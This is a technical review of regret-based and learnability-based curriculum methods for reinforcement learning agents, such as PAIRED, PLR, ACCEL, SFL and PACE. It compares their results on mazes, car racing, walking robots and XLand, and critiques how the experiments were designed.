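The mazes have 169 free squares. PAIRED's generator places the agent, then the goal and then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time. The agent sees only a small area around itself. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In one maze, Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, agents trained against a minimax adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random levels in none. In another, called Maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

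The comparison with random levels was uneven. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that the random levels had at most 25 blocks. When they allowed both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than random levels. PAIRED's original advantage over random levels may therefore have come from training with more blocks. The comparison with the minimax adversary does not have this problem, because that adversary used the same kind of generator as PAIRED.

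Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on a simulated hopping robot whose joints the generator could push. They raised the generator's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, a minimax adversary drove the return to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible, as the regret objective was meant to ensure, and its agent performed better with new masses and friction.

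### Replaying random levels

PAIRED's generator learns slowly, so its levels may lag behind the agents. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) has no learned generator. It draws levels at random and keeps a buffer of those from which the agent seems to have the most to learn. Before each episode, it replays a level from the buffer with a fixed probability and otherwise draws a new one.

The score comes from the agent's own predictions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function V(s), which predicts the return from state s onwards. The error at step t is

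δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

If the agent expected a return of 0.2 but is then one step from a goal worth 0.9, its prediction error is large. The original PLR scores a level by the average size of such errors, whether positive or negative. It chooses levels to replay partly by score and partly by how long ago the agent last attempted them, because old scores may no longer be accurate.

Jiang and colleagues analysed PLR as a game with two teachers, one that maximises regret and one that picks levels at random. If the program replays levels with probability p and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within

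2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

The bound shrinks to 0 as p approaches 1, but the program must keep drawing new levels to fill the buffer. Robust PLR avoids the problem by using new levels only to compute their scores. The agent trains only on replayed levels, so the random teacher no longer influences the policy. With p = 0.5, this discards half of the data the agent collects.

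Jiang and colleagues also changed the score to bring it closer to regret. One version, positive value loss, counts only errors that suggest the agent could do better than it predicted:

score = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0).

The constant λ controls how much errors later in the episode contribute. The other version subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. If the agent once earned 0.9 on a maze and now predicts 0.3, the score is 0.6.

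Each method trained agents on mazes with up to 25 blocks for 250 million steps, in ten runs. The average return over eight test mazes, most of them designed by hand, was 0.0 for the minimax adversary, 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for random levels, 0.5 for PLR and 0.6 for robust PLR. When robust PLR ran for twice as long, so that its agent received as many updates as PLR's, the average rose to 0.7.

The second experiment used a car-racing game in which up to 12 control points define a track. Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which 12 points cannot describe, so the tests were outside the training distribution. Robust PLR did significantly better than PLR despite making half as many updates. Both did better than training on random tracks, while PAIRED did worse. The agents did not need to train on Formula One circuits, but the random tracks already contained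 some of the same features, such as hairpin bends.

### ACCEL's small edits

PLR finds useful levels only by chance, which becomes less likely as the number of level parameters grows. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL, which extends PLR with POET's idea of altering earlier levels. After the agent trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding a wall or raising the stumps by 0.2. It then tests the agent on the edited level without training and stores the level if its positive value loss is high enough.

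Editing levels works only if similar levels tend to have similar regret. Edits to a useful level then often produce other useful levels, and many small edits can add up to a complex level. ACCEL usually starts from empty rooms or nearly flat courses.

ACCEL was tested on twelve mazes and six kinds of course for the two-legged walker. The walker's training courses had eight parameters, including minimum and maximum obstacle sizes. The table gives average results over five runs for the mazes and ten for the walker.

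| Method | Test mazes solved | Average return of the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 5% | −6.3 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −2.9 |
| Random levels | 62% | 61.1 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 102.5 |
| ACCEL | 90% | 202.8 |

The maze results for PAIRED and the minimax adversary come from Jiang and colleagues, who trained their agents for longer but on mazes with fewer blocks. The program that Portelas and colleagues built to follow the walker's progress averaged 79.1. It had worked well with two parameters but poorly with eight.

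In a separate test on mazes, replacing ACCEL's random edits with extra random levels lowered the share of mazes solved from 79% to 58%. Using an editor trained to raise the score instead of random edits lowered it to 74%. Starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker, whose average return was only 140.9 when ACCEL started from random courses.

The agents trained on grids 15 squares wide. On random mazes 51 squares wide, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a strategy that works for mazes of any size if all the walls connect. At 101 squares, ACCEL's success rate fell to 7 or 8%, depending on its starting levels, and robust PLR's to 4%.

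### ACCEL and POET

ACCEL used 2.07 billion simulation steps to train the walker with eight parameters. The paper says this is less than 0.5% of POET's total, but its introduction says 0.05%. The higher figure is more plausible because one of POET's main runs trained on up to 258 million episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. That is at most 516 billion steps, and 2.07 billion is 0.4% of that. Part of the saving probably comes from training one agent with PPO instead of a population with evolution strategies.

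For a more direct comparison, new ACCEL agents were trained with POET's original five features, but without stairs. As training progressed, the buffer contained more and more "extremely challenging" courses, a grade that POET had solved only with transfers between agents. On new courses of this grade, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for robust PLR's agents and 2% for those trained with the program from Portelas and colleagues. ACCEL's agents also succeeded on 12% of courses with stairs, which they had never seen.

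However, ACCEL rarely succeeded on six extremely challenging courses that POET had created and solved. Its average success rate was 12% on one course and at most 3% on the others. Nine of the ten ACCEL agents solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. POET's agents had an easier task, because each had to solve only one fixed arrangement of obstacles, whereas ACCEL's agents met a new arrangement on every attempt.

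ACCEL's experiments did not test POET's agents on the mixed courses, so they don't measure how much more general ACCEL's agents are. ACCEL's agents are probably more general, because no POET agent could solve most of the 80 courses in the earlier test. For a single very hard course, POET's specialist is still the better choice.

### Weak antagonists and imperfect scores

PAIRED measures regret against the antagonist instead of the best possible policy, so if neither agent can solve a difficult but feasible maze, its estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible one. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by training a population of agents and comparing the best with the average. They also tried a version with only two agents, which takes less compute, and counted whichever did better on a level as the antagonist. On complex mazes, both versions did better than training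 on random levels or with the minimax adversary, but worse than ordinary PAIRED. The researchers suspect this is because the generator can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

*Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) replaces the antagonist with an older copy of the agent. The score is the current agent's return minus the older copy's, so the generator searches for levels on which the agent has just improved. This avoids training a second agent. But the score measures recent progress, so it is 0 even for a solvable level if both copies still fail on it.

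PLR and ACCEL need no antagonist, but their scores depend on the agent's own value function. Jiang and colleagues call positive value loss highly biased because it measures what the agent's current policy achieves, which may be far from the best. Using the highest past return removes some of this bias, but it cannot show that a maze is solvable if the agent has never solved it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues cite later evidence that common estimates follow the agent's success rate more closely than they follow true regret. This evidence led other researchers to propose learnability as a score.

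### Training the generator

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains why PAIRED's generator is hard to train. The generator makes a long series of choices and receives a reward only after both agents have attempted the finished level. Those agents also keep changing, so a level that once earned a high reward may later earn nothing.

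The way the generator builds a level can greatly affect the results. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that chose the contents of the grid square by square. The mazes its agents solved had an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual generator. They suspect that the untrained generator built mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and every maze had a regret of 0.

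Mediratta and colleagues identified two further problems. First, the generator's choices often became too predictable early in training, which narrowed its range of designs, so they added a bonus for varied choices. Second, in the car-racing game, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist. After 5 million steps, it still could not drive round simple tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Because simple tracks already produced high regret, the generator had no incentive to build harder ones.

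To fix this, they had the protagonist imitate the antagonist as well as learn from its own rewards. They also tried replacing the learned generator with ACCEL's random editor, while still measuring regret with two agents. With these changes, versions of PAIRED did better than robust PLR in car racing and about as well as ACCEL in mazes. Jiang and colleagues had earlier combined PAIRED with a replay buffer. This raised its average return in the test mazes from 0.2 to 0.4, but in car racing it still did worse than training on random tracks.

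### Regret that training cannot remove

Even with a perfect measure of regret, an agent may have regret that training cannot remove. For example, two levels may look identical to the agent, each with two doors, of which it may open only one. A reward of 1 is behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other. The best policy for each level earns 1, but an agent that cannot tell the levels apart can do no better than choose at random. Its regret is then 0.5 on each level, and training cannot reduce it on both.

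Now suppose the agent has a regret of 0.4 in some ordinary mazes it could learn to solve. A generator that maximises regret will keep presenting the two doors, so the agent will not improve in the mazes. The minimax-regret guarantee limits only the worst case, so an agent with a regret of 0.4 in the mazes satisfies it as well as one that solves them all.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues credit Beukman and colleagues (2024) with identifying this kind of stagnation. Proposed remedies for the weaknesses of regret include scores that reward novelty, diversity or learnability. Li and colleagues, for instance, compare what the agent observes on different levels and remove levels that resemble others in the buffer. This would leave room for the ordinary mazes. Learnability would not help in the example, because the agent picks the right door half of the time, the rate at which p(1 − p) is highest.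 Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that similar floors may appear under any score.

### Generating instructions and levels together

The methods so far change the level but keep the agent's task fixed, such as reaching a goal or walking to the right. ATLAS, a 2025 method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, generates both the level and the task. It applies robust PLR and ACCEL to pairs of an instruction and a grid world. When most pairs were solvable, these two adaptive methods did no better than random combinations.

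ATLAS writes each instruction as a reward machine, a diagram of states and transitions that records progress. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent faces a ball, and reaches the final state when the agent faces a red square. Only the last transition earns a reward. A neural network takes the diagram as input, so the same agent can follow instructions it has not seen before.

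The version based on ACCEL can edit the objects and rooms in the grid or the steps of the instruction. It can also use partial success. If the agent reached the ball but not the red square, the program may make "go to a ball" the complete instruction, or it may start a new level from the point the agent had reached, with only the red square left to find.

In the main experiment, random pairs were so rarely solvable that they taught the agent almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL raised the share of solvable pairs in the buffer to nearly 100%. On a test set of 150 hand-designed problems, their agents came within about 1 to 3 percentage points of what they scored when most pairs were solvable. Selecting by regret, which was meant to deal with impossible tasks, therefore helped most where such tasks were common.

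Both versions of ATLAS reached similar final results, although ACCEL learned faster at first. ACCEL also performed well when it started only from single rooms with one object and one-step instructions. Its performance fell by about 40% when it made one edit at a time instead of a long series, and also fell significantly when it could edit only the grids or only the instructions. More complex instructions remained difficult. When training used instructions with several alternative routes to completion, robust PLR's success rate on the test set fell by about 35%.

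ATLAS widens what a generator can change, but the designer still has to provide the objects, the commands and a program that detects when the agent has carried out each command. Jiang and colleagues describe the same limit for levels, where choosing parameter values by regret cannot make up for free parameters that do not cover the kinds of variation the agent will meet later. For example, a car trained on every possible bend will have no experience of rain if all the tracks were dry.

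## Tests of adaptive curricula against random and easy levels

Adaptive curricula need more computation than random levels. PLR and ACCEL use part of their simulation time to score levels, and PAIRED has to train a second agent. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the resulting agent is better than one trained with the same total amount of computation on random or easy levels.

### What regret estimates select

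In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined which levels score highly on the common regret estimates. They used JaxNav, in which a simulated wheeled robot must drive to a goal without hitting walls, sensing its surroundings only through laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which an agent trained with PLR had success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and compared the regret estimates for each level with the agent's success rate.

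If reward depends only on success, the regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as p rises. The estimate based on the agent's highest past return instead rose slightly with p. Positive value loss was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as levels the agent could still learn from. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because the robot sees too little of the map to predict its returns well.

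They propose scoring levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The score is 0 at p = 0, 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 again at p = 0.9. The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how far its success rate can still rise. The formula comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed that in two simple learning problems, choosing the task with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

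The table shows the buffers' contents, averaged over training. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) is the method Rutherford and colleagues built around the new score.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, highest past return | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
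| ACCEL, highest past return | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| All random levels drawn by SFL | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL mostly replayed levels that the agent could already solve. The levels in their buffers were no more learnable than random levels, and the agent solved nearly all random levels either almost always or almost never.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) also reports that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Three of its four authors had worked on *No Regrets*, so this is not fully independent support.

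### Sampling for learnability

SFL measures the success rate directly. In JaxNav, it draws 5,000 random levels at regular intervals, lets the current agent attempt them without learning, and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on these until the next draw. In some other environments, new random levels make up part of the training set.

The extra attempts take little time if the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. A JaxNav run took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with random levels or ACCEL, and 84 with robust PLR. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer training updates in JaxNav to make up for the extra time it takes compared with ACCEL. With a slow simulator, the extra attempts could take much longer.

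They also changed the test, because hand-designed mazes are an arbitrary sample. They drew 10,000 random levels that were known to be solvable and let each agent attempt every level ten times. They then retested each agent on the levels where it had done worst. Without the retest, the measured performance on those levels would be too low, because some levels end up in the worst group through bad luck.

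In JaxNav, all the training methods, including training on random levels, produced agents that performed about equally well on average over all 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels. In mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed set, but SFL again did better on the worst random levels. When the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed almost equally well. In a version of JaxNav with four robots on one map, PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels, while SFL did better than all three. Adaptive selection therefore helped mainly with a minority of difficult levels, and only when the score used to select training levels was good enough to identify useful ones.

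Further experiments support the view that the score was the problem. Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL with the score 1 − p and drew only solvable levels, which comes close to using true regret. This version performed as well as learnability in JaxNav with one robot. Without the restriction, it did poorly because it favoured impossible levels. Using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL also improved both methods.

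They then gave the same score to every level that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This did better than PLR and ACCEL but worse than scoring by p(1 − p). Part of the gain therefore comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves, as Goal GAN's labels also do.

Learnability requires each attempt to end in clear success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in deterministic environments. They suggest using the variance of the returns where outcomes are less clear. SFL also relies on random sampling to find good levels, and this sampling may fail when the space of levels is very large.

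### Separating the curriculum from the easy start

When ACCEL beats random levels, the reason may be that it starts with easy ones, since the two-legged walker did much worse when ACCEL started from random courses. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested this explanation by training five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen curricula. They ran each combination of robot and curriculum with five random seeds, for a total of 350 runs. The robots were Go1, Go2, Barkour, Spot and W01-TEK, which was built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology.

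Eight numbers describe each terrain: the height and wavelength of bumps, the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. Lengths scale with the size of the robot. To make a terrain easier, the program moves all eight numbers towards their values for flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat).

At full difficulty, d is 1. At d = 0.25, a 16-degree slope becomes 4 degrees and a 4 cm high block becomes 1 cm high. The policy receives no information about the terrain ahead, so the robot can react to it only on reaching it. The robot succeeds if it never falls and ends the episode far enough from its starting point.

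Uniform randomisation trains the robot on random terrains at full difficulty. Two controls change only the difficulty, without adapting it to the robot's performance. The easy control shrinks every random terrain to d = 0.1, and the mixed control draws a new d between 0 and 1 for each terrain.

The terrain curriculum is a hand-designed rule, adapted from a 2021 method by Rudin and colleagues that roboticists now commonly use. It keeps 256 random terrains for the whole run, each with its own difficulty, and 32 copies of the robot attempt each one. If at least half of the copies succeed, the terrain's difficulty rises by 0.1. If fewer than half succeed and the copies also cover less than half the distance they were told to walk, it drops by 0.1. Once a terrain passes full difficulty, its difficulty resets to a random level.

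The other ten curricula were robust PLR, robust PLR with learnability as its score, ACCEL, PAIRED, and three variants each of ACCEL and PAIRED. Every robot learned with PPO, for 300 million steps on W01-TEK and a billion on the others.

### Results on five robots

The robots were tested on four sets of terrains. Three contained random terrains at quarter, half and full difficulty. The fourth was a held-out set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, arranged in regular patterns that no curriculum used for training. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by three of the robots on the quarter-difficulty and held-out sets.

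| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Go2, random | Go2, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Easy control | 61.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 23.8 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed control | 61.2 | 42.5 | 25.9 | 27.4 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 34.1 | 27.7 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
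| Robust PLR with learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 22.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL with learning progress | 64.0 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 59.0 | 30.1 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

For each combination of robot and test set, Gilewicz and colleagues formed a top group, consisting of the best method and every method that was not significantly worse. Five robots and four test sets gave 20 groups. No method was in all 20. The terrain curriculum was in 13 and ACCEL in 11, while uniform randomisation and robust PLR were in none. The mixed control, which does not adapt, was in seven, more than robust PLR with learnability, which was in five.

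On all three robots in the table, the method that did best on random terrain at quarter difficulty did not do best on held-out terrain. On Go1, the easy control and the terrain curriculum were almost equal on random terrain, at 61.6% and 62.3%, so the curriculum would have seemed unnecessary from that test alone. On held-out terrain, the easy control fell to 38.6% and the terrain curriculum to 45.8%.

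ACCEL and the easy control draw new terrains from the same generator, so comparing them shows what ACCEL's selection and editing add. On held-out terrain, ACCEL was ahead on all five robots by 2 to 10 percentage points, so the easy start does not explain all of its success there. The mixed control was harder to beat. ACCEL was ahead of it by about 3 to 6 points on four robots and a point behind on W01-TEK. The terrain curriculum was clearly ahead of the mixed control only on Go1 and Barkour, and within half a point on the other three. Adaptive choice seems to have added something, but much of the improvement over uniform randomisation came from including easier terrain.

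Robust PLR and uniform randomisation also draw levels from the same distribution but select them differently. On random terrain at quarter difficulty, robust PLR did significantly better with the Go1 and Barkour robots, but not with the other three.

### Why random terrain did so badly

*No Regrets* found random levels hard to beat, but in the experiments by Gilewicz and colleagues they were never among the best. The range of terrain is a likely reason. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the range so that full-difficulty terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for W01-TEK, then used the same range for the other robots. At full difficulty, the best curriculum succeeded in 43.5% of attempts on W01-TEK and 19.1% on Go1, but in no more than 5% on the other three.

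Uniform randomisation came closest to the best method on W01-TEK, the robot for which the terrain range was designed. On quarter-difficulty terrain, it scored 84.5% on that robot, against 91.2% for the best method, and 34.9% on Go1, against 64.0%. At full difficulty, Go1 succeeded in only 3.9% of attempts after training on that same distribution, compared with 13.2% after training on easy terrain, apparently because it learned too little from terrain that was too hard. In *No Regrets*, by contrast, the agent solved an average of 69% of random levels during training. The need for a curriculum therefore depends partly on how well a designer has chosen the range.

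Adapting added little time here, except with PAIRED and its variants, which took nearly twice as long as the other methods. The others all took about the same time on a given robot, even though those with a buffer spent between a fifth and a quarter of their steps scoring terrains without training. The terrain curriculum needs no buffer or learned score, but its designer must know which changes make terrain easier.

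### Limits of the benchmark

All 350 runs used PPO, so another learning algorithm might benefit more or less from a curriculum. On Go1 and Barkour, performance was still improving when training ended, and the rankings could change with longer training.

The top groups are only a rough guide. Forming them took 260 comparisons, and Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct the significance tests for multiple comparisons. Even if all the methods were equally good, a method would fall outside a top group by chance a dozen or more times. The rule also favours erratic methods, because a large spread between runs makes it hard to show that a method is worse. On W01-TEK, one PAIRED variant averaged 70.3% (standard deviation 26.4 points) and was in the top group, while the easy control averaged 90.2% (standard deviation 0.7) and was not. The same variant came first on all four of Spot's test sets but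 succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts on Go2's quarter-difficulty terrain.

The held-out terrains are a limited test of generalisation because they contain no new kinds of obstacle, though some obstacles are larger than in training. Trenches, for example, are up to 20 cm wide, while training gaps were at most 6 cm. The benchmark's results are also weak evidence against SFL because it does not test the method as Rutherford and colleagues designed it. The benchmark uses the learnability score in robust PLR's buffer, whereas the original SFL regularly builds a new buffer from thousands of random levels.

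### Scoring levels by parameter change

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much training on it changes the agent's policy network. The program lets the agent attempt the level, makes a trial update from the weights θ to θ′, and computes

score = ‖θ′ − θ‖²/α,

where α is the step size. It then discards the trial update and stores the level if its score is high enough.

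The formula follows from treating the update as one small step along the gradient. Suppose the network has a single weight, the return rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight, and α is 0.1. The weight then moves by 0.3, so the return should rise by about 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The formula also gives 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9. But PPO takes several steps based on noisy data, so a large change in the weights may not mean a large improvement. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation, not as an exact description of training.

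The experiments compared PACE with random levels, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, using ten seeds per method. The table gives the average success rate on 12 mostly hand-designed mazes and the average reward on 20 levels of Craftax, a survival game with several floors and many kinds of enemy.

| Method | Mazes solved | Craftax reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 59.9% | 27.7 |
| PLR | 70.1% | 25.4 |
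| Robust PLR | 65.0% | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 65.0% | 22.7 |
| PACE | 82.8% | 31.2 |

PACE also solved 72.3% of random mazes 51 squares wide after training on mazes 15 squares wide. In Craftax, it was the only adaptive method that beat random levels. The paper gives PACE's aggregate Craftax score as 0.694 in the text and 0.750 in a table, but PACE comes first in both.

Yuan and colleagues also used the test levels (12 mazes and 20 Craftax levels) to choose settings such as the buffer size, so the levels were not fully held out. They did not compare PACE with SFL or with a control trained on easy or mixed levels without adaptive selection. For the mazes, they could have created such a control simply by placing fewer walls, a change that had already affected the earlier comparison between PAIRED and random levels. PACE's lead over random levels may therefore be partly due to their difficulty, although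 this would not explain its lead over ACCEL, which starts from empty rooms.

### A teacher that observes the student's scores

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, study the case where a designer can use only a few training environments per agent. Their method, SHED, trains a second policy, the teacher, to choose these environments for the agent, the student. Before each choice, the teacher receives the student's scores on 10 or 15 fixed evaluation environments, which represent the student's policy. It then outputs the parameters of the next training environment.

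After the student trains in the chosen environment, the program evaluates it again. The teacher's reward is the total improvement across the evaluation environments, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Each choice requires a full round of student training, so collecting experience for the teacher takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues therefore also train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to predict how a student's scores would change after training in a given environment. The teacher learns from both these predictions and real students.

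Each student trains in 50 environments, and then a new student starts from scratch. The tests covered the two-legged walker with eight terrain parameters, mazes that ChatGPT built from general descriptions, and Lunar Lander, in which the teacher sets gravity, wind and turbulence. In the final round, students trained with SHED had the highest average performance on random test environments over five runs in each domain. The paper shows these results mainly as plots. SHED also did better than a version of itself without the diffusion model.

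Training the teacher took about 2,500 environments, the same number that 50 students would use, so the method is best suited to training many similar agents. The comparison included random levels, PAIRED and two versions of ACCEL, one of which cleared its buffer for each new student. It did not include SFL or a control with easy or mixed levels. These omissions matter because a student that uses many of its 50 environments on impossible courses has few left to learn from.

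## What task generators need from a designer and what they leave out

Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, review earlier work on generating tasks, including Goal GAN, POET and the mutual-information method of Gupta and colleagues. They object that most of it either requires prior knowledge or control of the environment parameters or produces only tasks from the training distribution. They therefore use a learned model to generate imaginary tasks instead.

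The objection combines a claim about what a person has to provide before a generator can start with a claim about which tasks the generator can produce. The table compares four kinds of generator on both points.

| Method | What a person supplies | What varies | What stays fixed | Controls environment parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN | A goal space, a distance measure and a tolerance | The goal | The maze, the body and the dynamics | No |
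| Tasks by mutual information | An environment to explore and the number of codes | The reward | The terrain, the body and the dynamics | No |
| POET | A simulator that builds courses, a way to describe the ground, and limits on the return | The shape of the ground | The body, the friction and the way the reward is computed | Yes |
| Regret-based design | A simulator with free parameters, and their ranges | Whatever the parameters describe, such as walls or bends | Everything else, usually including the kind of goal | Yes |

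POET and regret-based design need to be able to reset an environment to any setting of its free parameters. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) describe this ability as a core assumption of all methods in their field, and say that simulators nearly always allow it, though it may be impossible in the real world. The other two methods don't need this control, although Goal GAN still relies on prior knowledge for its goal space.

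The claim about the training distribution is harder to assess, because an adaptive generator changes that distribution as it runs. Goal GAN eventually proposes points that the untrained ant could not have reached, and POET's late courses are very different from the flat ground it starts from. Both move beyond their initial distribution but stay within the larger space of tasks they can represent. Lee and Chung consider a stricter setting, in which the designer fixes a set of training tasks and the agent may not interact with any others before the test. In that setting, a generator that builds new courses in the simulator already has access to tasks that the agent is not supposed to have.

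Designers may have to do much of the work themselves. *Active Task Randomization* (Fang, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) generates tasks for a robot arm that pushes, pulls and places objects. Each task description lists the objects with their types and sizes, their arrangement, the skills the robot should use and the camera position. People designed this format, the program that turns a description into a simulated scene, and a test of success for each skill. Random descriptions often specified impossible tasks, such as placing the table on the rack. The method therefore scores each candidate by its expected return plus 0.1 times its distance from earlier tasks, which favours tasks that are both feasible and unfamiliar. The score selects only among descriptions that fit the format people designed.

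### Why a curriculum cannot add tasks

If Θ is again the set of all parameter settings and E(θ) is the level that the simulator builds from the setting θ, the tasks that can occur are

{E(θ) : θ in Θ}.

At time t in training, the generator draws θ from a probability distribution Pₜ over Θ. A curriculum might raise the share of courses with high stumps from 1% to 50%. But a task outside Θ has probability 0 under every Pₜ, so no curriculum can include it. This is true whether the generator draws tasks at random, mutates them or trains a network to propose them, because each method returns a member of Θ.

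Wang and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their first POET paper, where they wrote that POET keeps producing harder and more varied problems only as long as the environment space and available computation allow.

The argument concerns only the tasks an agent can practise, and an agent may still succeed at others. ACCEL's walkers crossed 12% of courses with stairs, although none of their training courses had any. Such success depends on how well the policy generalises, which the curriculum can improve only indirectly. The other option is to enlarge Θ, which normally takes more work from a designer, although a generator that writes program code starts with a far larger space.

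### Rare tasks, new combinations and missing features

How much a generator can help with a new task depends on where the task lies relative to the generator's parameter space. Some new tasks lie inside the space but are rare. Suppose a walker's courses have eight parameters, each drawn uniformly, and the test course has very wide pits, low stumps and smooth ground, which requires every parameter to fall within a particular tenth of its range. Random sampling produces such a course with probability 0.1⁸, or once in a hundred million draws. A curriculum that follows the walker's progress or regret can generate such courses often. Most of POET's and ACCEL's successes are on tasks of this kind.

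Other tasks combine familiar features in a new way. If the designer allows only stumps or only gaps on each course, the walker never encounters a stump at the far edge of a gap. Once the designer allows both obstacles on one course, the generator can produce this combination, but rarely does. Letting features combine freely efficiently enlarges the task space, since 20 obstacles that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations.

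Finally, a generator cannot produce a task with a feature that its task space cannot express. If no parameter sets the friction, for example, no arrangement of stumps and gaps will make the ground icy. Adding ice may be easy if the simulator already models friction, because the designer only has to make it a parameter. It is harder if someone first has to write the physics. When Wang and colleagues enlarged POET's space, new courses kept appearing for longer, but none of them had icy ground.

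### XLand and AdA

A hand-made task space may be large enough to contain most of what an agent needs to practise. DeepMind tested this idea with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*.

Up to three players move over a landscape of floors and ramps that contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Goals are built from a set of about 200 simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. A goal can be met in up to three ways, each requiring up to three conditions at once. This gives more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ games for two players. A world nine tiles square can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. In hide and seek, one of the simplest games, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen.

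Most random tasks were too easy or too hard, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. The agent and a control policy that acted at random each attempted every proposed task ten times. The program kept a task if the control policy did badly and the agent usually beat it by some margin but rarely scored high. The program trained a population of agents and adjusted the filter's thresholds for each one during training. In one experiment, removing the filter cut performance by about 65%.

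The researchers tested the agents on 11,746 held-out tasks generated in much the same way as the training tasks. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of them, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible. They also designed 42 tasks by hand, many of which were very rare in the training distribution or outside it. On these, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 time steps, at least 65% of the best possible result.

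One hand-designed world could not have occurred in training because it had no ramp to its upper floor, where the agent had to reach a pyramid. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The slab, the floors and the gadget were all familiar, so the world tested a new combination of known features. The result is a single episode, reported without a success rate. Stooke and colleagues suggest that throwing objects around may be the agent's default behaviour when it has found no better approach.

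*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, extended XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them by experiment. The extended space contained more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The team's agent, AdA, used its memory to adapt over several attempts without changing its network weights.

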